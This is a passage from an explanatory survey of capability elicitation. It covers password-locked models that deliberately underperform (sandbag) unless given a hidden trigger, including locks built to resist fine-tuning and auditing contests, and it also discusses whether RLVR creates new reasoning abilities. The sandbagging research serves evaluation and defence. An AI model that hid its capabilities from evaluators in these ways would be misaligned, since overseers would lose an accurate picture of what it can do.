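When a base model fails a task completely, researchers usually can't tell whether it lacks the capability or just doesn't use it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities in models and then trying to recover them through fine-tuning. Their password-locked models do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password, but otherwise do it about as badly as a much weaker model.

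Making such a model takes two policies, or ways of answering. The strong policy gives good answers to a set of problems, and the weak policy gives poor ones. The researchers fine-tuned a capable model to imitate the strong policy when the prompt contained the password and the weak policy when it did not. The password doesn't help solve the problems, so the locked model possesses the capability in the sense defined earlier, but shows it only when the prompt contains the password.

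The experiment therefore has a known target score. Researchers can measure the model's score with and without the password, then fine-tune the model to raise the lower score without using the password. Suppose a model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it. If fine-tuning raises the lower score to 50%, it has recovered 80% of the gap. The remaining 10 points are a failure of the training, because the model was already able to score 60%. In an ordinary base model, the same shortfall might only mean that the model never had the capability.

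### The tasks and the models

Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks.

| Task | Model with the hidden capability | Model behind the weak policy | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 |
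| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 |

The researchers first fine-tuned the weak models to imitate the strong policy, because a small base model often makes no real attempt at a task. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test, so a model could not regain its score just by memorising answers to the test problems.

### Recovery from a few good demonstrations

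The first method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on high-quality answers, which for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4. On every task except MMLU, 4 demonstrations did nearly as well as 512, and one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because each answer is only one letter. Four MMLU answers carry at most 8 bits, far less than four complete programs, and are easier to memorise.

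With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to the scores they reached with the password on programming, mathematics and MMLU. On the program-explanation task, a large gap remained no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. They suspected that the demonstrations were the cause, because the strong policy for this task had gone through preference training and gave better explanations than the reference ones. When they used the strong policy's own answers as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared. An auditor with only the reference explanations would have underestimated the model without being able to tell.

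Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from a weak model, Llama-7B, many of which were wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, perhaps because they could not fully copy its mistakes, but here too they often remained far below their scores with the password. More answers of the same quality didn't help. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

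As a check, they also trained the locked models on the weak policy's own poor answers. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although the models could learn nothing useful from these answers. Some of the recovery may therefore occur because further training disturbs the lock, regardless of the data. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, and strongest when they trained for four times as many passes over the data.

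### Recovery spreads from one domain to another

A tester may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems that matter. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the others. They divided MATH by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU by groups of subjects. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from only one.

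Fine-tuning on one domain usually recovered almost all of the hidden capability in the others, though on MMLU recovery varied with the domain. Recovery spread even when each domain had its own password. This is good evidence that fine-tuning elicited existing capabilities, because demonstrations of programming can hardly teach a model to solve competition mathematics. However, models with several passwords were less firmly locked to begin with. They scored higher without a password and lower with one, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, like the difficulty levels in MATH.

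When the researchers left one domain out of the locking data, the locking spread to it anyway, and the model performed badly there too. Demonstrations from that domain did not make the model much easier to unlock. The paper describes training on them as not very effective, and its detailed results show that recovery needed about as many demonstrations as in a model locked on every domain.

In another variation, a format replaced the password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions restored its performance, even though the training that locked the model had included no correct solutions in that format.

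### Recovery from rewards alone

For some tasks, nobody can write good demonstrations, but a program can still check the model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on such tasks. For expert iteration, they had the model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in all. They also used a repeated form of DPO on pairs of the model's own answers.

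Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and program explanation when the weak policy was good enough. In mathematics, recovery failed when the weak policy was only as good as Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a MATH problem, because the model sampled too few correct solutions for training to reinforce (the sampling limit described earlier). Recovery also failed, for the same reason, when the weak policy drew tokens from a fixed random distribution.

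A model locked to a random policy would almost never answer correctly under ordinary prompts, so a tester who sampled it thousands of times would put its maximum performance near zero. Yet a few demonstrations recovered the capability, with only slightly more data than usual. A tester limited to ordinary prompts and sampling would conclude that fine-tuning had created the capability, although it was in the weights all along. Pass@k can therefore be low, even for a large k, when a few demonstrations would bring the capability out.

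*Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports the same contrast in newer models. SFT fully restored the coding performance of two locked versions of Qwen3-14B within about 100 training steps, while reinforcement learning failed on the more strongly locked one.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on a few mediocre answers and then applied reinforcement learning, which often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The answers can fall short of the model's full capability, as long as training on them makes the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

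### Models locked from the start

The main experiments all hide the capability by fine-tuning, which may make recovery too easy. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can leave an old ability intact under a thin wrapper, which might be as easy to remove as it was to add. A capability that has stayed hidden since pre-training could be harder to recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on transformers with 18 million weights, small enough to train from scratch. Each problem consists of four digits and the names of functions to apply to them in order. The strong policy applies all 32 functions correctly. The weak policy skips 16 of them, leaving the digits unchanged at those steps. Some models learned the task first and were then locked by fine-tuning, while others were trained on both policies from the start.

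The models locked from the beginning needed 2 to 4 times as much data as those locked by fine-tuning to reach the same level of recovery, but they still recovered with a small number of demonstrations. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those that had received more locking data were harder to unlock. This was a toy task, and the study did not pre-train a large language model with a lock, so it is unknown whether the same factor would hold for one.

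### One demonstration for a much larger model

The UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried password locks on larger models in a contest between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt met a hidden condition. The other team had to find out which models were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. The two locked models, Cedar and Oak, came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security exercises.

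Prompting improved Cedar's performance only a little, less than it improved some models with no hidden capability. Fine-tuning was much more effective. On every task where Cedar underperformed, training it on a single correct solution to that task by a Claude model raised its score above the level it reached with the password. Oak also recovered fully, although the researchers ran this test only after the contest. They chose the best training epoch by its score on the evaluation itself, so these gains are probably slightly overstated.

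Training Cedar on one demonstration from a science test raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points, but Oak barely improved when it was trained on one task and tested on another. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that recovery spreads even from one password to another, but their models hid capabilities in every domain tested. If a model hides only one dangerous skill, demonstrations of harmless skills may not recover it.

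A model's score with the password is not necessarily the best it can do, which is one reason some recovery rates exceed 100%. Oak's hidden condition was worth 13 points on the security exercises, but one demonstration added about 35. Undoing the lock can't explain the other 22 or so. The demonstration may also have corrected an ordinary weakness that the password left in place, such as poor use of the tools.

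### When the lock is harder

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of eliciting capabilities hidden by ordinary password locks and by a harder kind that also changes the model's internal representations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities in that study, but only fine-tuning did so for programming. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

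Le and colleagues then tested fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, using eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For each model, fine-tuning recovered on average between 90% and 103% of the gap, with no sign that larger models were more difficult. The paper's own method did about as well without changing any weights. It sets a few directions in the model's activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly. Because it uses the same values for every question, this edit can't supply answers, so the high scores confirm that the knowledge was already in the model.

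Fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap on a model with the harder kind of lock. The model still had the capability, since the password brought it to within 4 points of its original score. So fine-tuning can fail to recover a capability that a model has. The test covered only one fine-tuning set-up, and a longer run or better data might have succeeded.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got less encouraging results from ordinary locks. They used the locked Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs.

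| Method | Ordinary lock, base model | Ordinary lock, instruct model | Harder lock, base model | Harder lock, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

For the ordinary locks, a prompt with five examples worked much better than fine-tuning. The instruct model even stayed below 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it was probably still avoiding the right answers. The harder lock did not prevent recovery in the base model, which reverses the pattern Le and colleagues found.

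The amount of data could explain part of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main tests, which is very few single-letter answers by the standard of Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU result. Results also varied a lot between runs. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform, and it scored 27% on MMLU. Fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised its average score to 64%, but the standard deviation between runs was 19 points, so a tester who made only one run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 74% and the standard deviation was only 2 points.

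### Training that has nothing to teach

The clearest sign that fine-tuning has elicited an existing capability is that the model recovers it after training on data that could not have taught it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, looked for security flaws in programs. The table shows the share of hard-to-find flaws that each of three versions of the model reported.

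| Further training | Never locked | Ordinary password lock | Built to resist training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| 64 steps on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| 2 steps on a weaker model's answers about flaws | 24% | 61% | 8% |

The weaker model finds only about 8% of these flaws itself, but after two training steps on its answers, the ordinary locked model found 61%. After training on unrelated conversations instead, the locked model found 31%, practically the same as the never-locked model after the same training. In both cases, the training data contained almost none of the knowledge that the locked model recovered.

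The never-locked model got much worse under both kinds of training, so a low score afterwards does not prove that a lock has held. The training may have removed the lock but also damaged the capability. Even the version built to resist training reached 40% after 512 steps on unrelated conversations, again about the same as the never-locked model after 64 steps. Its resistance increased the amount of training needed, at least with this kind of data, but did not prevent recovery.

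### What a planted capability can show

A successful recovery in these experiments shows that fine-tuning can elicit a hidden capability, often with very little data. But by design, every model already had the capability, so the results don't show that the gains from ordinary fine-tuning usually come from elicitation.

Suppose that four demonstrations recover 95% of hidden capabilities. Someone then fine-tunes an ordinary base model on four demonstrations, and its score jumps. How strongly this suggests a hidden capability depends on how often four demonstrations produce such a jump in a model that lacks the capability. If this happens in 5% of cases, the jump multiplies the odds in favour of a hidden capability by 19. If it happens in half of them, the jump multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Experiments on password-locked models can provide the first rate, but the second has to be measured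 on models that never learned the material.

In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, models with nothing deliberately hidden also improved after one demonstration, in two cases by 10 points. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen, without any hidden skill at the game. In such a case, a steep gain from one demonstration is poor evidence of elicitation.

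Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences between their models and models whose capabilities are hidden naturally. A password lock can be a simple switch, whereas a real model's performance may depend on its context in much more complex ways. Their weak policies came from models trained to imitate the strong policy, so they still produced some correct answers for reinforcement learning to find, but a real model might produce none.

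The locked models were trained on the strong behaviour during the locking, so it was probably still prominent among the things they could do. An ordinary base model's pre-training text may contain only scattered examples of the relevant skill, and bringing it out could take far more than four demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures to elicit a capability than about deliberate sandbagging.

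Developers trained the hardest locked models to resist elicitation, which ordinary pre-training on text does not do. A recovery rate of 19% therefore suggests that developers who set out to conceal a capability could make it hard to recover, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to elicit a capability that nobody tried to hide.

A password lock hides only capabilities that some prompt can elicit, so a technique could fully recover every hidden capability and still miss those that a developer's much larger training run would add.

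## Does reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely?

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning found strategies nobody had shown them, so RLVR seems the kind of fine-tuning most likely to create capabilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. RLVR models beat the models they came from when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models usually solved more when each had hundreds. They conclude that current RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones.

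### How the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested RLVR models that other groups had trained directly from base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. Yue and colleagues also tested models on programming and problems with pictures, but the starting models there had already been through some fine-tuning, so those tests compare two fine-tuned models rather than a base model and its RLVR version.

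Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva (which includes many physics problems), and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The researchers then plotted pass@k against k.

The RLVR models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for strong AIME results, began up to 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind. The results were similar on the programming and picture problems.

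Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured both ends of the curve during training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
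| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in the share solved in one attempt and barely lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt share by 3 percentage points but lowered the 256-attempt share by more than 4. At the end, the trained model solved only 28% of the new problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256, so there was still a lot of room to make the base model's existing solutions more likely.

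With many attempts per problem, the base model overtakes the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same data. With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), three of the trained models solved slightly more of the new problems than the base model did, and all six did slightly better on MATH500. These differences are about a percentage point or less, so they are best described as a tie.

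### A crossing with two problems

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves each with probability 0.05 per attempt. After training, the model always solves A and never solves B. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k, while the trained model's is 50% for every k.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 13 | 49% | 50% |
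| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The curves cross at 14 attempts, and after that the base model leads only because of B. So if a crossing isn't due to sampling error, training must have made the model worse at one or more problems.

A crossing doesn't prove that training created nothing. If we add a problem C, which the base model can never solve and the trained model always solves, and a problem D that behaves like B, the base model levels off at 75% and the trained model stays at 50%. The curves still cross, at 22 attempts, even though the trained model can solve a problem the base model can't.

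The absence of a crossing doesn't prove that training created a new capability either. Under the reweighting formula with β = 0.1, the chances of solving A and of solving B would each rise from 5% to over 99.9%, so the trained model would stay ahead at every k without having gained anything new. More generally, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that ideal reweighting can't lower pass@k for any k, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1.

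Ideal reweighting therefore doesn't cause the losses behind a crossing. A likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every problem. If it almost never solves problem B, its attempts earn almost no reward, and updates from other problems can push it away from the approach B needs.

Yue and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for the base model's lead. The trained model's answers are less varied, so they raised its sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

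### Were the trained model's answers already likely?

Arguing that the base model already contained the solutions requires comparing the models on individual problems. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

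Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model was likely to write the RLVR model's answers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Low perplexity means the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities. The RLVR model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers.

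This perplexity check covered two AIME problems, with 16 answers per model for each, so it gives very little support to the paper's claim that all the RLVR model's reasoning paths are already in the base model. Perplexity is also a poor way to detect a single new idea. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million and the rest are ordinary, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution. The problem-by-problem comparison is better evidence because it shows the base model reaching the answers.

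### The contrast with distillation

Distillation produced a different pattern. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by its much stronger model R1. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k tested, while Oat-Zero-7B, an RLVR model made from the same base, lost its lead as k increased. They conclude that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns.

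That is plausible, since the solutions come from outside the model, but the curve alone doesn't establish it. As the two-problem example showed, a model can score higher than the base model at every k without solving any problem the base model can't. Stronger evidence would be problems that the distilled model solves and the base model misses even after many attempts.

Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT and another by DAPO, a version of RLVR, on the same set of problems. On Minerva, with 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 28 problems that the base model had missed and failed on 18 that the base model had solved. The RLVR model gained 12 and lost 34. With a single attempt, the RLVR model was ahead, at 41% against 36%. Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of solvable problems, while RLVR reduced it on four and raised it slightly on the two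 sets of AIME problems. The SFT model had example solutions to copy, while the RLVR model had only its own attempts to learn from, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Counting solutions kept, gained and lost

A pass@k curve averages over problems, so a newly solved problem can offset one that the model no longer solves. Wu and colleagues therefore sort problems by whether both models solve them at least once, only the trained model does (gained), only the starting model does (lost), or neither does. They used up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects, such as science, programming, logic and factual questions.

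| RLVR model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

By far the largest group is problems that the models could solve both before and after RLVR, and RLVR often made these much easier to solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL had a 96% success rate with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about family relationships, ProRL's success rate was 84% with one attempt and 88% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 14% to 100%.

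Losses outnumber gains for every model in the table. Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts will miss it in some runs. But luck should produce gains and losses about equally often, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses but can't explain 48 against 175.

A bigger problem is that many of the benchmarks left almost no room for gains. The starting model for the two 7-billion-weight derivatives had already solved all 30 problems from AIME 2025, all 40 from AMC 2023 and 499 of the 500 in MATH500. Across the three sets, a derivative could gain at most one problem but lose up to 569. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a strong starting model limits how many new solutions training can find. Their counts are good evidence that RLVR loses some solutions, but weaker evidence about how often it could find new ones on problems chosen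 because the starting model can't solve them.

The starting models in the table are not base models in the strict sense either. ProRL, for example, began from a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The counts show what RLVR added after that distillation, so a tester who had sampled only the original Qwen base model could have missed far more than 48 solutions. (The 48 problems, and a few puzzle types on which ProRL kept its lead, belong with the evidence that fine-tuning can create capabilities.)

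### Rewards that contain no information

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be very accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In the first version of the paper, rewarding particular wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding the model just for using the required format added 13.8.

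Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so whatever produced the 21 points was already in the model. Shao and colleagues suggest a mechanism. GRPO, the training algorithm, limits how much one update can change a token's probability to a fixed percentage of its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% can't go above 1.2% in one update, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates strengthen behaviors that are already common in the model. One such behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in the style of program code, which happens to help with these problems.

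Training with faulty rewards does not improve all models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that even the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review also cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

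*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and attributes the gains to memorised answers, but it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show. *Checking the Checkers* argues instead that the bias Shao and colleagues describe is too small to matter and that the result depends on the model's strength, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. According to the review, the question is open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

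Part of the gain may also reflect a poor starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers on RLVR, including this one, often compare the trained model with a badly prompted base model. They argue that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Shao's team later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that what they call a spurious prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in the earlier paper, the prompt helped nearly as much as training on random rewards.

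The instructions in the training data also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens and the rewards with coin tosses. The results for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. The instruction apparently puts the model into a useful mode, which random updates can reinforce.

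The random-reward results are good evidence that a large gain on an old benchmark can come entirely from eliciting existing capabilities or from recalling memorized answers. They fit the finding in *Mirage or Method?* that surprising results in reinforcement learning tend to appear where the model already suits the task. But they don't show that correct rewards work the same way on new and harder problems, where random rewards achieve little.

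### Better sampling from an untrained model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether one could get the benefit of RLVR without training. If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, making already likely solutions more likely, a suitable way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. They sample whole solutions in proportion to p^α, where p is a solution's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a solution that was 10 times as likely as another becomes 10,000 times as likely.

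Sharpening the distribution over whole sequences is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the first token can be a or b. Only one sequence starts with a, and it has probability 0.4. Three start with b, and each has probability 0.2. With α = 2, both methods square probabilities and then renormalize. Lowering the temperature squares the first token's probabilities, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, so the model picks b about 69% of the time. Sharpening whole sequences squares each sequence's probability, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for b, so the model picks a about 57% of the time. Sharpening whole sequences therefore favors a first step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

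Nobody can compute p^α for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under p^α, corrected for how easily the model proposes each of them.
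4. After several rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, whose problems are similar to those used for GRPO training. It did better than GRPO on some other kinds of tasks, such as the programming test HumanEval. It also kept the variety of the base model's answers, so its pass@k at larger k was well above that of the GRPO-trained model.

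The method is stronger evidence than pass@k in one respect, because it picked out good solutions using only the base model's own probabilities, with no answer key. But contamination would help this method too, since memorised solutions are also very likely ones, and two of the three models are from the Qwen2.5 family. Similar average scores also don't show that sampling and training solve the same problems.

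The method needs much more computation per answer than ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, describe the original algorithm as computationally demanding and slow to converge, and concentrate the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the one-at-a-time rewriting with a method that handles many candidates in parallel, and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations.

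### Right answers from wrong arguments

The main objection to the crossing is that pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Language models don't guess uniformly, but flawed reasoning can still produce the right number, and a large k makes this more likely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where a short list of options lets bad reasoning earn rewards.

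Yue and colleagues had anticipated that a model might reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so they read some of the solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one correct argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the RLVR model.

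These samples are small, and the checking may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is to a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later uses 805 where it had earlier calculated 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

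Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) An attempt counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, the score for a problem is

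CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G−D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula, with D counting all the right answers.

There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and report results under three rules, accepting a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were positive. They also checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

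They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model again caught up with the RLVR model on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found correct arguments as well. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

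The judge's mistakes affect how far this result can be trusted. If the base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 100 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those, there is an 87% chance that it accepts at least one and the problem counts as solved. Wrong acceptances therefore tend to help the base model at large K, so they probably don't explain the gap. Wrong rejections could produce a gap if the judge, itself a reasoning model, more often rejects sound reasoning written in the base model's less tidy style. The gap remained even when every verdict had to be positive, but the study tested only one pair of released models, and each AIME has only 30 problems.

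If the solutions were judged correctly, the RLVR model soundly solved more AIME problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model did. By that measure, training created a new capability, though the base model might also find sound solutions to the problems it missed if given more attempts. The result also removes much of the evidence that RLVR narrows what a model can do on these problems.

This finding is compatible with the view that RLVR works mainly by reweighting, and the theory in the same paper supports that view. Wen and colleagues assume that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. They show that GRPO then makes sound reasoning more likely on average, even though it rewards only the answer. For this to work, the model must already produce some sound solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes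 a model's output distribution and not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Rewarding a model's final answers does not always improve its reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025), models trained on two kinds of puzzle with fully checkable solutions scored better, but often by relying more on superficial shortcuts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that two measures of reasoning quality fell on some tasks. But on the hardest MATH problems both measures rose, one from 0.23 to 0.51, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The paper suggests that reasoning improves when a task can't be learned without it.

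Programming problems can be graded without a judge, because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions on these problems too when both get enough attempts. In the counts by Wu and colleagues on LiveCodeBench v5, an earlier version of ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21, but the two larger models lost only slightly more than they gained. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 5 and lost 6, and Skywork-OR1-7B gained 5 and lost 7. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their other counts depend on checkers that may check only the final answer, and that with thousands of attempts even rare checker mistakes can affect the result.

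### Does this carry over to frontier models?

None of these studies compares a frontier developer's base model with its RLVR version. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR research uses models with at most 32 billion weights because of the cost. Most of the training also used problems that the model answers in a single response, which a program then marks. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that RLVR might go beyond the base model with longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

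A stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so RLVR has more solutions to reinforce and may have fewer left to create on a fixed benchmark. But a stronger model also gets some reward on harder problems, and practice on those could help it solve others that it previously couldn't. Tools and feedback during an attempt also change which solutions the model can find at all. In the nine-step example, checking each step reduced the number of attempts needed from a billion to about ninety.

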